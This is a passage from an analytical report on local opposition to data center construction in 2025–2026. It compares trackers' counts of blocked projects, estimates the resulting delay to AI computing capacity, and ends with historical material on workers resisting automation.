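Lists of projects have the opposite fault, because they tend to omit the ones that died early. American wind developers usually report a project to the government once they have a signed contract. When Stokes and colleagues checked their data against a separate list of 42 opposed projects, 25 were missing, most of them canceled or stalled. Opponents' greatest successes may go unrecorded, since no list includes the projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight. The Berkeley survey suggests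 that developers do avoid places where they expect opposition.

### Whether the opposition was the cause

A project canceled after public opposition may have failed for another reason. In the Berkeley survey, developers gave more than one primary cause for 58% of their most recent cancellations. The causes also overlap, since restrictive zoning ordinances often result from opposition. The Sightline Institute, a nonprofit, analyzed 55 fossil fuel export projects proposed in the Pacific Northwest over ten years and found that companies had scrapped 40 and completed six, according to Grist. This count includes every proposal, but it doesn't show how much of the result was due to opposition, because Sightline credited activism, regulation and changing energy prices together.

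A single case can sometimes show that local opposition stopped a project. In the Indian state of Orissa, a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources planned a bauxite mine to supply its aluminum refinery. After prolonged protests, the national government revoked the project's environmental permits in 2010, and Vedanta's shares fell by around 10%. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the mine needed the consent of the local village councils, and all 12 refused. Because their consent was required, there is little doubt that their refusal stopped the mine.

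Vedanta's refinery kept going by obtaining ore from elsewhere, although it shut down at times and the company abandoned a $1.5 billion expansion. Solar developers can also move to another county when one refuses them, so the losses from individual projects do not add up to a loss for the whole industry. World Resources Institute's *Clean Energy's Growing Problem* cites a projection of wider effects, in which local laws in six Great Lakes states reduce large-scale solar development by 18% by 2040. That would mean losing about eight gigawatts of capacity and $4.8 billion of investment, but developers would still build most of the solar power otherwise expected.

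## Local refusal of data centers

A company that wants to build a data center needs land, a large supply of electricity, often water, and usually several votes by local officials. Residents can use almost any of these requirements to delay a project, and can use some to stop it. By late 2026, Americans were doing so often enough that three organizations were publishing totals, which disagree, partly because the organizations count different things.

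### How a data center gets approved

The order of steps varies by place, but an American project typically starts with an option on land. The developer pays the owner for the right to buy a site later at an agreed price, and doesn't have to buy it if permission to build is refused. Residents may know nothing about the plan at this stage, because some developers have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements. Some states have restricted these agreements out of concern about the secrecy, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), a newsletter from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centers.

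The developer must next comply with zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build and where. Large sites are often farmland, so the developer has to ask for rezoning. A planning commission usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then an elected council or county board decides. Rezoning is often the residents' best opportunity to stop a project, because elected officials generally have wide discretion over whether to change the rules and much less over a project that already complies with them.

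Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, describes 16 disputes up to March 2025, several of which ended at this step. In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan after residents pressed the authorities to refuse the rezoning. The city of Peculiar, Missouri, moved to strike data centers from its zoning code, which blocked a $1.5 billion project. A zoning commission's recommendation isn't final, however. In Fort Worth, Texas, the commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later.

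Residents lose this opportunity where zoning already allows a data center "by right". After neighbors near Richmond, Virginia, complained about noise and appearance, the developer DC Blox withdrew its plan. Three months later, it proposed a building a third of the size on a part of the same site that didn't need rezoning.

Opponents who lose the rezoning vote can still contest the power supply. A large data center may need a new substation and transmission lines, and a state regulator may have to approve them. In Fairfax County, Virginia, residents had fought a $165 million project called Plaza 500 since 2022. When the county's supervisors gave it initial approval in September 2024, the opponents turned their attention to the substation, which needed approval from the state's utility commission. Water regulations can give opponents another chance. The Fort Worth developer still had to satisfy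 the city's water regulations after winning its zoning, and opponents planned to intervene in that process too.

Many projects also depend on a tax abatement, a government's promise to charge less tax for a number of years. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project and an abatement for it in December 2023. A newly elected board voted in 2024 to renegotiate the deal, and then to consider returning more than 500 acres of Amazon's land to agricultural zoning.

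Finally, the developer needs permits for the building itself. The planning commission of Santa Clara, California, refused one in March 2024, but the city council granted it on appeal that August. Opponents can also challenge approvals in court. Activist groups have filed at least three lawsuits against the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, the largest project in the report.

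### From the town meeting to the ballot box

Amazon's plan for a data center in Warrenton, Virginia, met resistance at nearly every stage. In 2023, more than 500 people came to a town council meeting, and nearly 130 spoke against the project, including the actor Robert Duvall. But in April 2024, town staff approved the site plan for a 220,000-square-foot campus, subject to 27 conditions.

A local group, Citizens for Fauquier County, also sued over the project's special use permit and over emails that the town had withheld. The town at first blocked the group from appealing to the zoning appeals board, and later paid for the board's legal defense.

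Between 2023 and November 2024, voters voted out every council member who had backed the data center, leaving a council made up entirely of opponents. A court also ordered the project to halt for at least a year. By March 2025, Amazon had the land and an approved site plan but couldn't build.

Elections have sometimes worked faster. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the port authority canceled it the following month. On November 3, 2026, voters in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's plan for a $1 billion data center with a capacity of up to 1.4 gigawatts (Herrera, 2026, *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting*). A recall doesn't by itself revoke approvals that a company already holds, so the outcome for Meta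 depends on what Piqua had granted before the vote and what the new officials can legally take back.

A local vote can also fail to stop a data center. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, and construction began within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Esquel's vote against its mine wasn't binding either, but the provincial government later took the residents' side. Opponents of a data center similarly need an official or a judge with the power to act on their refusal.

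### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells the detailed versions of its reports. Its researchers look for disputes in local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They call a project "blocked" when the authorities permanently reject it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition, and "delayed" when opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

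The headline figures add the two categories together. The first report, which covers roughly two years up to March 2025, put the total at $64 billion. The total for the second quarter of 2025 alone was $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 11/14/2025* (2025). For all of 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion, and Fortune counts at least 48 projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The total fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

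These figures don't rise steadily, though newspapers have usually presented them that way. If the $98 billion and the $156 billion are both right, the other three quarters of 2025 totaled less than $60 billion, and the second quarter of 2026 was well below the same quarter a year earlier. A single project can be worth more than $10 billion, so one withdrawal can change a quarter's total a great deal. The figures also can't be added together, because the 2025 total and the first report both cover the first three months of that year.

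The trend is clearer for outright cancellations. Heatmap, an energy news and data company, counted two American data centers canceled after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* puts the capacity lost in 2025 at no less than 4.7 gigawatts. Fortune reports over 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

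### Why a delay is not a cancellation

Only $18 billion of the original $64 billion was for blocked projects. The other $46 billion was for ten delayed projects, seven of which had won an important local approval at some point. One was the Santa Clara building, which opponents held up for about five months. A delay that short costs an owner only a small part of a project's value, while a cancellation costs all of it, so a total that counts both equally overstates opponents' success.

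The $18 billion figure is also less reliable than it looks. Tract's Arizona plan accounts for $14 billion of it, but three months after withdrawing that plan, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so it kept the original on its list as blocked. Without the Arizona plan, opponents blocked less than $4 billion in projects over about two years. DC Blox's original plan also stayed on the blocked list, despite the company's smaller building near Richmond.

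Three of the 16 projects had no published value and so are not included in the $64 billion, which is too low in that respect.

Some of these data centers might never have been built anyway. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, has criticized reports on construction delays for treating unfounded announcements of gigawatt-scale projects as real. If a speculator with no customer abandons a project after a hostile meeting, the opponents may have stopped very little. Data Center Watch acknowledges that opposition is not the only cause of delays, which also depend on grid connections, incentives and market conditions.

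### The third quarter of 2026

Two other trackers, which count only cancellations, have figures for July to September 2026. One of them, Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's estimate of their value as $64 billion, which matches the total in Data Center Watch's first report only by coincidence.

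Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value for the same three months at about $130 billion, twice as much. The difference must come from which projects each tracker includes and how it values them. Developers disclose planned spending for only about 60% of data center projects, so any dollar total must either omit some projects or estimate their spending. Heatmap thinks its figure is probably too low, partly because it leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoriums.

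Relae's list suggests that local governments have become more willing to refuse data centers. They formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. In Data Center Watch's first report, developers withdrew four of the six blocked projects. The numbers are small and come from different trackers, but the shift would matter because a developer can more easily try again after withdrawing than after a ban.

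Heatmap also reports that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, well above the 30% that Franks and colleagues found among mining disputes. By value, developers had canceled only about a fifth of the contested investment by October. They had canceled projects worth $260 billion since January, and projects worth roughly $1 trillion still faced opposition. Many of the remaining disputes were presumably undecided, so the final share could be higher or lower.

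No tracker has published a reliable figure for the share of proposals that meet opposition. Opponents disrupted 45 projects in the second quarter, a number equal to more than half of the new large projects that Data Center Watch began following in those months, according to *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界 that relays a Bloomberg report. But some of the 45 may have been older proposals, and a tracker of opposition is more likely to notice contested projects. The true share could be well under half and still exceed the 17% that Stokes and colleagues found for American wind farms.

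### How opponents organized

In its first report, Data Center Watch found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. The count rose to 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Part of the increase reflects a wider search, since the first report covered only 28 states. Growth also seems to have slowed sharply in the second quarter, when the count was 843.

Many groups form to oppose a single proposal. They have no legal structure and little money, and they mostly write letters and speak at public meetings. Others are existing civic associations or local chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club, which have staff and can afford lawsuits. In northern Virginia, where the industry is most concentrated, conservation groups and homeowners' associations founded the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023, and it had 41 member organizations by early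 2025. McAdam thinks movements usually begin in much this way, with existing groups taking up a new purpose.

Nine of the 16 disputes in the first report were in Virginia. The state's 42 opposition groups had not kept the industry out, but they had learned how local approval works, and people elsewhere could copy them. Early in 2025, Data Center Watch predicted that other states would follow Virginia's pattern as their own construction grew, and the later counts support this.

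### Moratoriums before there is a project

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building a kind of project. Local governments often adopt one to write rules on noise, water and distance from homes before they have to decide on an application. In 2026, some began adopting moratoriums before any developer had applied.

Data Center Watch's September briefing lists several local moratoriums on data centers. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when it adopted a six-month halt in August, but developers had approached towns nearby. The same month, Independence County, Arkansas, also without a specific proposal, imposed a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited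 water supply.

A developer can wait out a six-month moratorium on data centers while it negotiates for power, and the town may end up with clearer rules that make later approvals easier. A five-year moratorium is long enough to send almost any developer elsewhere. Any tally of local moratoriums therefore needs to separate short planning pauses from long halts and permanent bans, just as a tally of projects needs to separate delays from cancellations.

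Places that already host data centers have also adopted moratoriums. In September 2026, the trade publication DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data center applications. Loudoun has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, so its residents are familiar with them.

An early moratorium shifts the burden of acting from opponents to the developer. Once a developer has applied, opponents must organize within a few months, often against a company that has spent a year preparing. If a moratorium is already in force, the developer has to persuade officials to lift it or wait for it to expire. This may be why the newer campaigns can succeed with little protest. Acting early also makes the campaigns' effect harder to measure, since there may never be a canceled project to count.

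### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Voters in 13 states decided local questions about data centers on the day of the midterm elections, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (Ruddock, 2026), published by the advocacy group Free Press. Herrera cites preliminary results from Redbud Consulting, a polling and data firm, in which voters sided against data centers in 37 of the 38 local contests with complete counts, so the title's "everywhere" is a slight exaggeration.

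Other tallies differ because they cover different contests. Data Center Watch's September briefing listed 17 ballot measures that had advanced during the 2026 election cycle. Redbud's larger number includes the recall in Piqua, a vote on officials rather than a measure, and probably includes small local questions that the earlier list missed. Redbud's number leaves out contests with incomplete vote counts, so a final tally should be somewhat higher. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) says only that voters in "dozens" of cities approved restrictions or bans.

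The measures also took different forms. In Ohio, where voters in at least 14 municipalities approved bans or other restrictions, some measures changed zoning rules, some challenged a rezoning that officials had already granted, and others amended a city's charter. Some would stop a project already proposed, while others were precautions by towns that had seen what happened in neighboring towns.

The result of 37 out of 38 can't be generalized to all American towns, because a question tends to reach the ballot where opponents have collected signatures or officials already favor restrictions, and data centers were likely to lose in those places. But the elections are evidence against a common complaint about social license, that a noisy minority can pass for the whole community, since people who never attend planning meetings also voted and sided with those who do.

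The votes are weaker evidence about how much the issue matters in elections for higher office, where voters also weigh many other issues. In September, Data Center Watch reported limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides who wins.

### What residents object to

The first report lists the most common complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. Its descriptions of the 16 disputes give a rough idea of how often each comes up. Noise appears in eight, more than any other specific complaint. Electricity demand or rates appear in four, and the look or height of the buildings in three. Opponents in Prince William County and Culpeper County, Virginia, wanted to protect historic sites. In Cascade Locks, residents also doubted the developer's credibility.

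None of the 16 descriptions mentions jobs lost to automation, or AI itself.

Later accounts put more weight on money. CRE Daily names affordability and the environment as the main sources of opposition in 2025. Fortune quotes a resident who complained that utility customers, not the developer, pay for any new infrastructure a project requires. Ruddock quotes an organizer in El Paso, Texas, who said rural people saw the same officials who were closing their schools for lack of money give billions to data centers.

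Republican officials more often object to tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats more often object to environmental damage and resource use. Among politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Big data centers tend to be in Republican-leaning states, so that split probably has more to do with where companies build than with which party dislikes data centers more.

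National coverage mentions AI more often. AFP connects the November votes with anger over the AI boom. The Bloomberg report that 金融界 relayed says many people fear that the systems data centers run will threaten their jobs. Herrera cites Pew Research Center polls in which most Americans opposed data centers and felt more fear than hope about AI. Early in 2025, Data Center Watch cited a survey in which a majority supported data centers in general, but most were skeptical of having one nearby. The surveys may have asked different questions, but they suggest that opposition has spread beyond people who object only to a data center near their home.

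Residents may leave AI out of local disputes because it isn't what bothers them, and they would object just as much to a warehouse that made the same noise and used the same amount of power. Or they may dislike AI but know the rules well enough to choose arguments that can win. A planning board can generally refuse a rezoning over traffic, noise or water, but a refusal based on what AI might do to accountants in another state would be hard to defend in court.

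Some evidence favors the second reading. A petition against a data center in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, over a third of all signatures on such petitions in that period. In early 2025, Data Center Watch had found only about 31,000 signatures on all the petitions it had identified since 2022. The Tennessee signers can't all live near the site, but those far away may be concerned about electricity prices or the environment, so the petition doesn't show how many opponents are thinking about AI.

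How much local refusal can slow automation depends on whether residents object to the building or to AI. If they object to noise and bills, a developer can redesign the building, pay for the substation, or move, and the opposition should fade. AI could then spread through the same residents' workplaces without any objection from them. If they object to AI, no change to the building will satisfy them. A survey could help separate these motives by offering residents the same building, with the same noise, water use and tax payments, and telling some that it would run AI and others that it would store medical records. None of the trackers has done anything like this. Until somebody does, it is safer to accept residents' stated reasons in the 16 early disputes and to treat fear of AI as a plausible, growing, but unmeasured part of the later ones.

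### Opposition outside the United States

Opposition to data centers outside the United States has been tracked much less. Data Center Watch first tracked it in its report on the second quarter of 2026 and found campaigns in several European countries, Australia and South Africa, according to 凤凰网's *843个反对团体遍布49州，数据中心在美国建不动了* (2026). As in the United States, these campaigns target particular projects, planning approvals and resource use. Some have started to coordinate across borders.

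European campaigners have also followed the American example in timing their protests. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* describes "days of action" that the Stop Dirty Data Centres campaign organized after the American midterms. The European Commission has proposed rules on disclosing how efficiently data centers use energy and water. Disclosure would give residents better evidence for a planning hearing but no power to refuse a project.

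Projecting the American cancellation rates onto these countries would be risky. American opponents have done well largely because towns and counties control zoning and elect the officials who decide, so a few hundred angry voters can replace a council. Where a national ministry or a regional planning body decides, the same number of opponents will have less leverage and may need to win in court or persuade a national government.

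## How much blocked data centers slow AI

By October 2026, developers had canceled $260 billion of data center projects after local opposition. Heatmap compares this with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend on data centers and AI that year. The ratio, about a third, overstates how much of the buildout opponents stopped, because a project's price usually covers several years of spending, some of the canceled projects were unlikely to open anyway, and others have moved.

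The gross loss from blocked data centers is the total value or capacity of the projects that opponents stop. The net loss is how much less computing capacity exists at a given date than would have existed without opposition. Only the net loss slows AI, and nobody has measured it directly. The best indirect evidence comes from forecasters who track individual sites, because they have to lower their forecasts when capacity is actually lost.

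SemiAnalysis, which checks permit filings against satellite images, has hardly changed its forecasts of data center construction. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and its forecast for colocation, in which one company builds a data center and rents it to others, moved by less than 5% (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*).

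Their explanation is that opponents mostly stop projects that exist only on paper. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new users, mostly data centers, although statewide demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. One company announced Data City, a five-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. Many moratoriums also cover places where nobody was building. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, had less than five megawatts planned.

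SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and has a commercial reason to disparage other people's. A more serious limitation is that the steady forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about 2028. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so most of those due in 2026 had their land and permits before opposition surged. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025.

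J.P. Morgan analysts also expect the effects to come later, with the risk beginning in 2028, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通：美国数据中心建设或放缓 风险料从2028年起显现* (2026). In a November 4 note, they predicted no major change to 2027 spending plans because most of those projects were already financed and under construction. Texas worried them most because its newly elected governor had campaigned for a moratorium. Among the listed developers with high-yield (riskier) debt that the bank tracks, about 78% of planned capacity was in Texas.

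### Ways around a refusal

A company that loses a vote often has another site ready, because hyperscalers acquire land in several places at once. Developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere have no public rejection to cite. They then try a friendlier jurisdiction or a modified design. Some choose old industrial land or land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals.

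Data center developers blocked by one local government may not have to go far to build. In early 2026, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted 5–2 against rezoning land for a $1.5 billion campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026). In April, county officials approved a different company's project at San Marcos worth more than $10 billion, Knuhtsen and colleagues report. An AI developer that rents its computers has little reason to care which of the two companies owns the building.

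Developers can also use existing sites. xAI put its Colossus 1 data center in a converted warehouse, and former bitcoin mines already have large power connections. Another option is to build smaller data centers. In an August 2026 note, Morgan Stanley wrote that "opposition scales non-linearly with size" and advised developers to stay below regulatory thresholds, such as 50 megawatts in New York (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*).

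Moving data centers to another country would be a larger change than moving them to another state. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect foreign markets to receive more attention, but they also expect investment to move to Louisiana and North Dakota, where it would stay under American law.

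Generating power on-site can spare a data center a long wait for a grid connection, but it also gives opponents more to oppose. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico depended on two gas power plants of its own. The state found that both could emit far more nitrogen oxides than the limit the company had proposed. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, it postponed its decision and ordered a hearing. The same month, the state land office refused to let the plants' new gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells in April, but these also needed the pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of it. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Opposition didn't cause all of the delay, because the paperwork also had faults. Knuhtsen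 and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can add enough months to make it miss strict deadlines.

The most distant alternative is to put data centers in orbit. According to Herrera, Elon Musk wrote after the November elections that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now." Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and would gain from such a move. His remark doesn't show what computing in orbit would cost or when it could begin, so it is of little use to a company that needs capacity in 2028.

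### Converting lost capacity into lost time

Since most of these alternatives take longer than the original plan, the net loss is easiest to understand as a delay. Suppose computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, and opposition leaves it a share *x* below where it would otherwise have been. To make up the difference, capacity has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*), which takes

ln(1 ÷ (1 − *x*)) ÷ ln(*g*) years

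where ln is the natural logarithm. With a 10% shortfall, capacity has to rise from 90 to 100. That takes about eight weeks if capacity doubles each year and about five if it triples.

Recent growth lies between those rates. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. The table illustrates the delay, in weeks, for several shortfalls.

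| Shortfall in total capacity | Capacity doubles yearly | Capacity grows 2.6 times | Capacity triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 25% | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| 50% | 52 | 38 | 33 |

The shortfall in the formula is a share of total capacity, but opponents mostly block new capacity. If capacity grows to 2.6 times its starting level in a year, that year's additions make up about 62% of the year-end total. Blocking a tenth of them therefore leaves the total about 6% short, a delay of three and a half weeks. If opponents blocked a tenth of the additions every year, the delay would level off at just under six weeks.

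The delay will keep growing only if opposition reduces the growth rate itself. If it cut yearly growth from 2.6 times to two, AI developers would need more than four years to reach a level they would otherwise have reached in three. There is no clear sign of this yet. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but Epoch AI says any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips.

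Davis and Olson report that SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, and that nearly half of that is already at an advanced stage of construction. By October 2026, New York's pause on environmental permits for larger data centers had delayed almost one gigawatt. Losing that much in a year when the industry adds 50 gigawatts would delay AI capacity by about five days. Losing the 4.7 gigawatts that opponents stopped in 2025 would mean a delay of about three weeks, or half that if half the capacity were built elsewhere.

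These conversions are only illustrations, based on the assumptions that every gigawatt is equally useful for AI and that all the lost capacity was due in the same year. They also leave out 2026, when the projects developers canceled in the first nine months were worth more than twice as much as those canceled in all of 2025. A similar calculation for 2026 could easily give a delay of six weeks or more, before accounting for any relocation.

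### Power, equipment and finance

Data centers also open late for reasons that have nothing to do with their neighbors. In early 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open on time. At least 16 gigawatts were due, across roughly 140 projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also delayed.

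If the estimate held for all new AI capacity, and capacity would otherwise have grown 2.6 times, the delay would be 11 to 20 weeks. Sightline attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, so opposition accounts for only some of those weeks.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject the estimate. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than the five gigawatts that Sightline counted as under construction in the United States. They also argue that the projects not yet under construction were never realistic candidates for 2026. Sightline didn't expect most of those projects to open on time either, so here the two firms disagree mainly about whether anyone should have counted on them. If SemiAnalysis is right, 11 to 20 weeks is too long.

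Electricity seems to be a bigger obstacle than opposition for now. Morgan Stanley projected that American data centers would be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, before counting faster sources such as gas turbines and fuel cells. It estimated that getting a grid connection takes five to seven years in some regions. In the same note, the bank warned that "capital alone no longer clears a site" and that investors should assess political backlash as they do land, power or labor. It thought developers could resolve complaints about water, farmland and emissions through better design, but not "societal objections."

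Equipment is scarce too. One transformer part takes three to five years to arrive, and several large manufacturers have sold the output of their main product lines three to four years ahead, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Financing may also tighten. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Delays are riskier for a company that relies on borrowing, because it owes interest before the data center earns anything.

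When transformers are the scarcest input, stopping one data center may cause little net loss because another can open sooner. If a developer cancels a real order for transformers, the manufacturer gives its place in the queue to the next buyer. But opponents can also make shortages worse by fighting the power lines, substations and pipelines that data centers need. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, officials denied the power company Talen Energy's request to rezone land for a data center linked to nearby energy infrastructure. Residents worried about electricity costs and the lack of openness in planning.

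After the November elections, Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, told investors that political resistance added to existing difficulties with power, permitting and financing, and could bring longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays. She also noted that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had "struggled to advance" (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

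Oracle's executives told investors in September that they did not assume every project would be finished on time. They said they had backup options, opened large campuses in phases, and had sites in several countries. Oracle has also taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays at the $165 billion Project Jupiter. It has good reason to reassure lenders, because it has more than $125 billion in debt and other notes payable. But its backup plans suggest that Oracle would lose less capacity from one refused site than the site's size implies.

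### Why automation may slow less than construction

AI developers use chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and they can shift many chips between the two uses. For example, a developer that expected 100,000 chips, with 60,000 for training and 40,000 for customers, might get only 90,000. If it uses 10,000 fewer chips for training, customers can keep automating work as planned, but the next model will arrive later.

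Existing capacity also becomes more productive. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a 10% shortfall in serving capacity amounts to a delay of less than four weeks. The estimate uses an index of differences between chips, so much of the gain depends on installing new hardware. Some of that hardware can replace older chips in buildings that already have permits.

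The leading AI developers may be able to avoid the effects of a general shortage of computing capacity for a while. According to Epoch AI, they use a minority of the world's AI computing capacity, and rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand faster than the total. Its *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If the leading developers come to use most of the world's capacity, they will have less room to take it from others, and slower construction will affect them more directly.

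Lost capacity still matters when customers want more than developers can supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect slower construction to prolong the shortage. If prices rise as a result, deployers will presumably postpone uses of AI that barely pay for themselves, but they have less reason to postpone automation that saves a large salary.

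Local refusal of the largest data center campuses could delay the training of future models more than the use of current ones. The computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI says this growth makes it easier to train more capable models. Morgan Stanley expects the largest projects to face disproportionate opposition. Delaying future models would be little help to people whose jobs current models can already do.

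## Workers' bargaining over automation

Workers whose jobs AI can already do may still be able to withhold their labor. Their leverage depends on how much output stops without them and how long their employer would need to replace them. When dockworkers walk out, ships start waiting the same morning, whereas a company might manage for weeks without its marketing copywriters. Workers also have more leverage if a law or contract requires the employer to consult them before automating.

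Automation also weakens strikes, because machines that can do the workers' jobs can keep running during a strike. Workers therefore have the most bargaining power before an employer installs the machines, much as a mine's neighbors do before construction.

Even strong unions can seldom make an employer give up a machine for good. Suppose new equipment would save a company $50 million a year, and a strike would cost it $10 million a day. Five days of striking would cancel the first year's savings. But at a discount rate of 10%, savings of $50 million a year indefinitely are worth $500 million today, so the company would do better to sit through a strike of up to 50 days than to give up the equipment. It might do better still to avoid the strike by offering the workers part of the $500 million, so a strong union will often end up accepting the equipment in exchange for payment.

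### The threshing-machine riots

English farm laborers had much less to bargain with in 1830. Many spent the winter threshing, beating harvested grain with hand tools to loosen it from the husks. Threshing supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. That August, riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year.

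Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines had caused the riots or were just located in places already prone to unrest. They identified machines from agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared a riot, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, one that affects riots only through its effect on machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest as the others. If machines caused riots, these parishes should have had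 fewer machines and fewer riots in the 1830s.

They did. After adjusting for population, region and other differences, the researchers found about 0.033 fewer recorded machines in a parish made up entirely of heavy soil than in a parish without any, and 0.214 fewer riots. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots per machine

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements mentioning machines in only 36 of them, so the data probably omit most of the machines. If the data included one in nine machines everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

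Machines led to fewer riots where laborers could find other work. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of the parishes nearest to industrial towns as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive because they could not use the soil test on the smaller samples. If it is right, anger over automation depends partly on whether workers can find other jobs, and AI may also be able to do the work in several of the fields they would turn to.

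It is less clear whether the riots slowed mechanization. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier draft of the article, reported in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published abstract omits this finding, so the finding is weak evidence that machine breaking works.

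### The West Coast agreement of 1960

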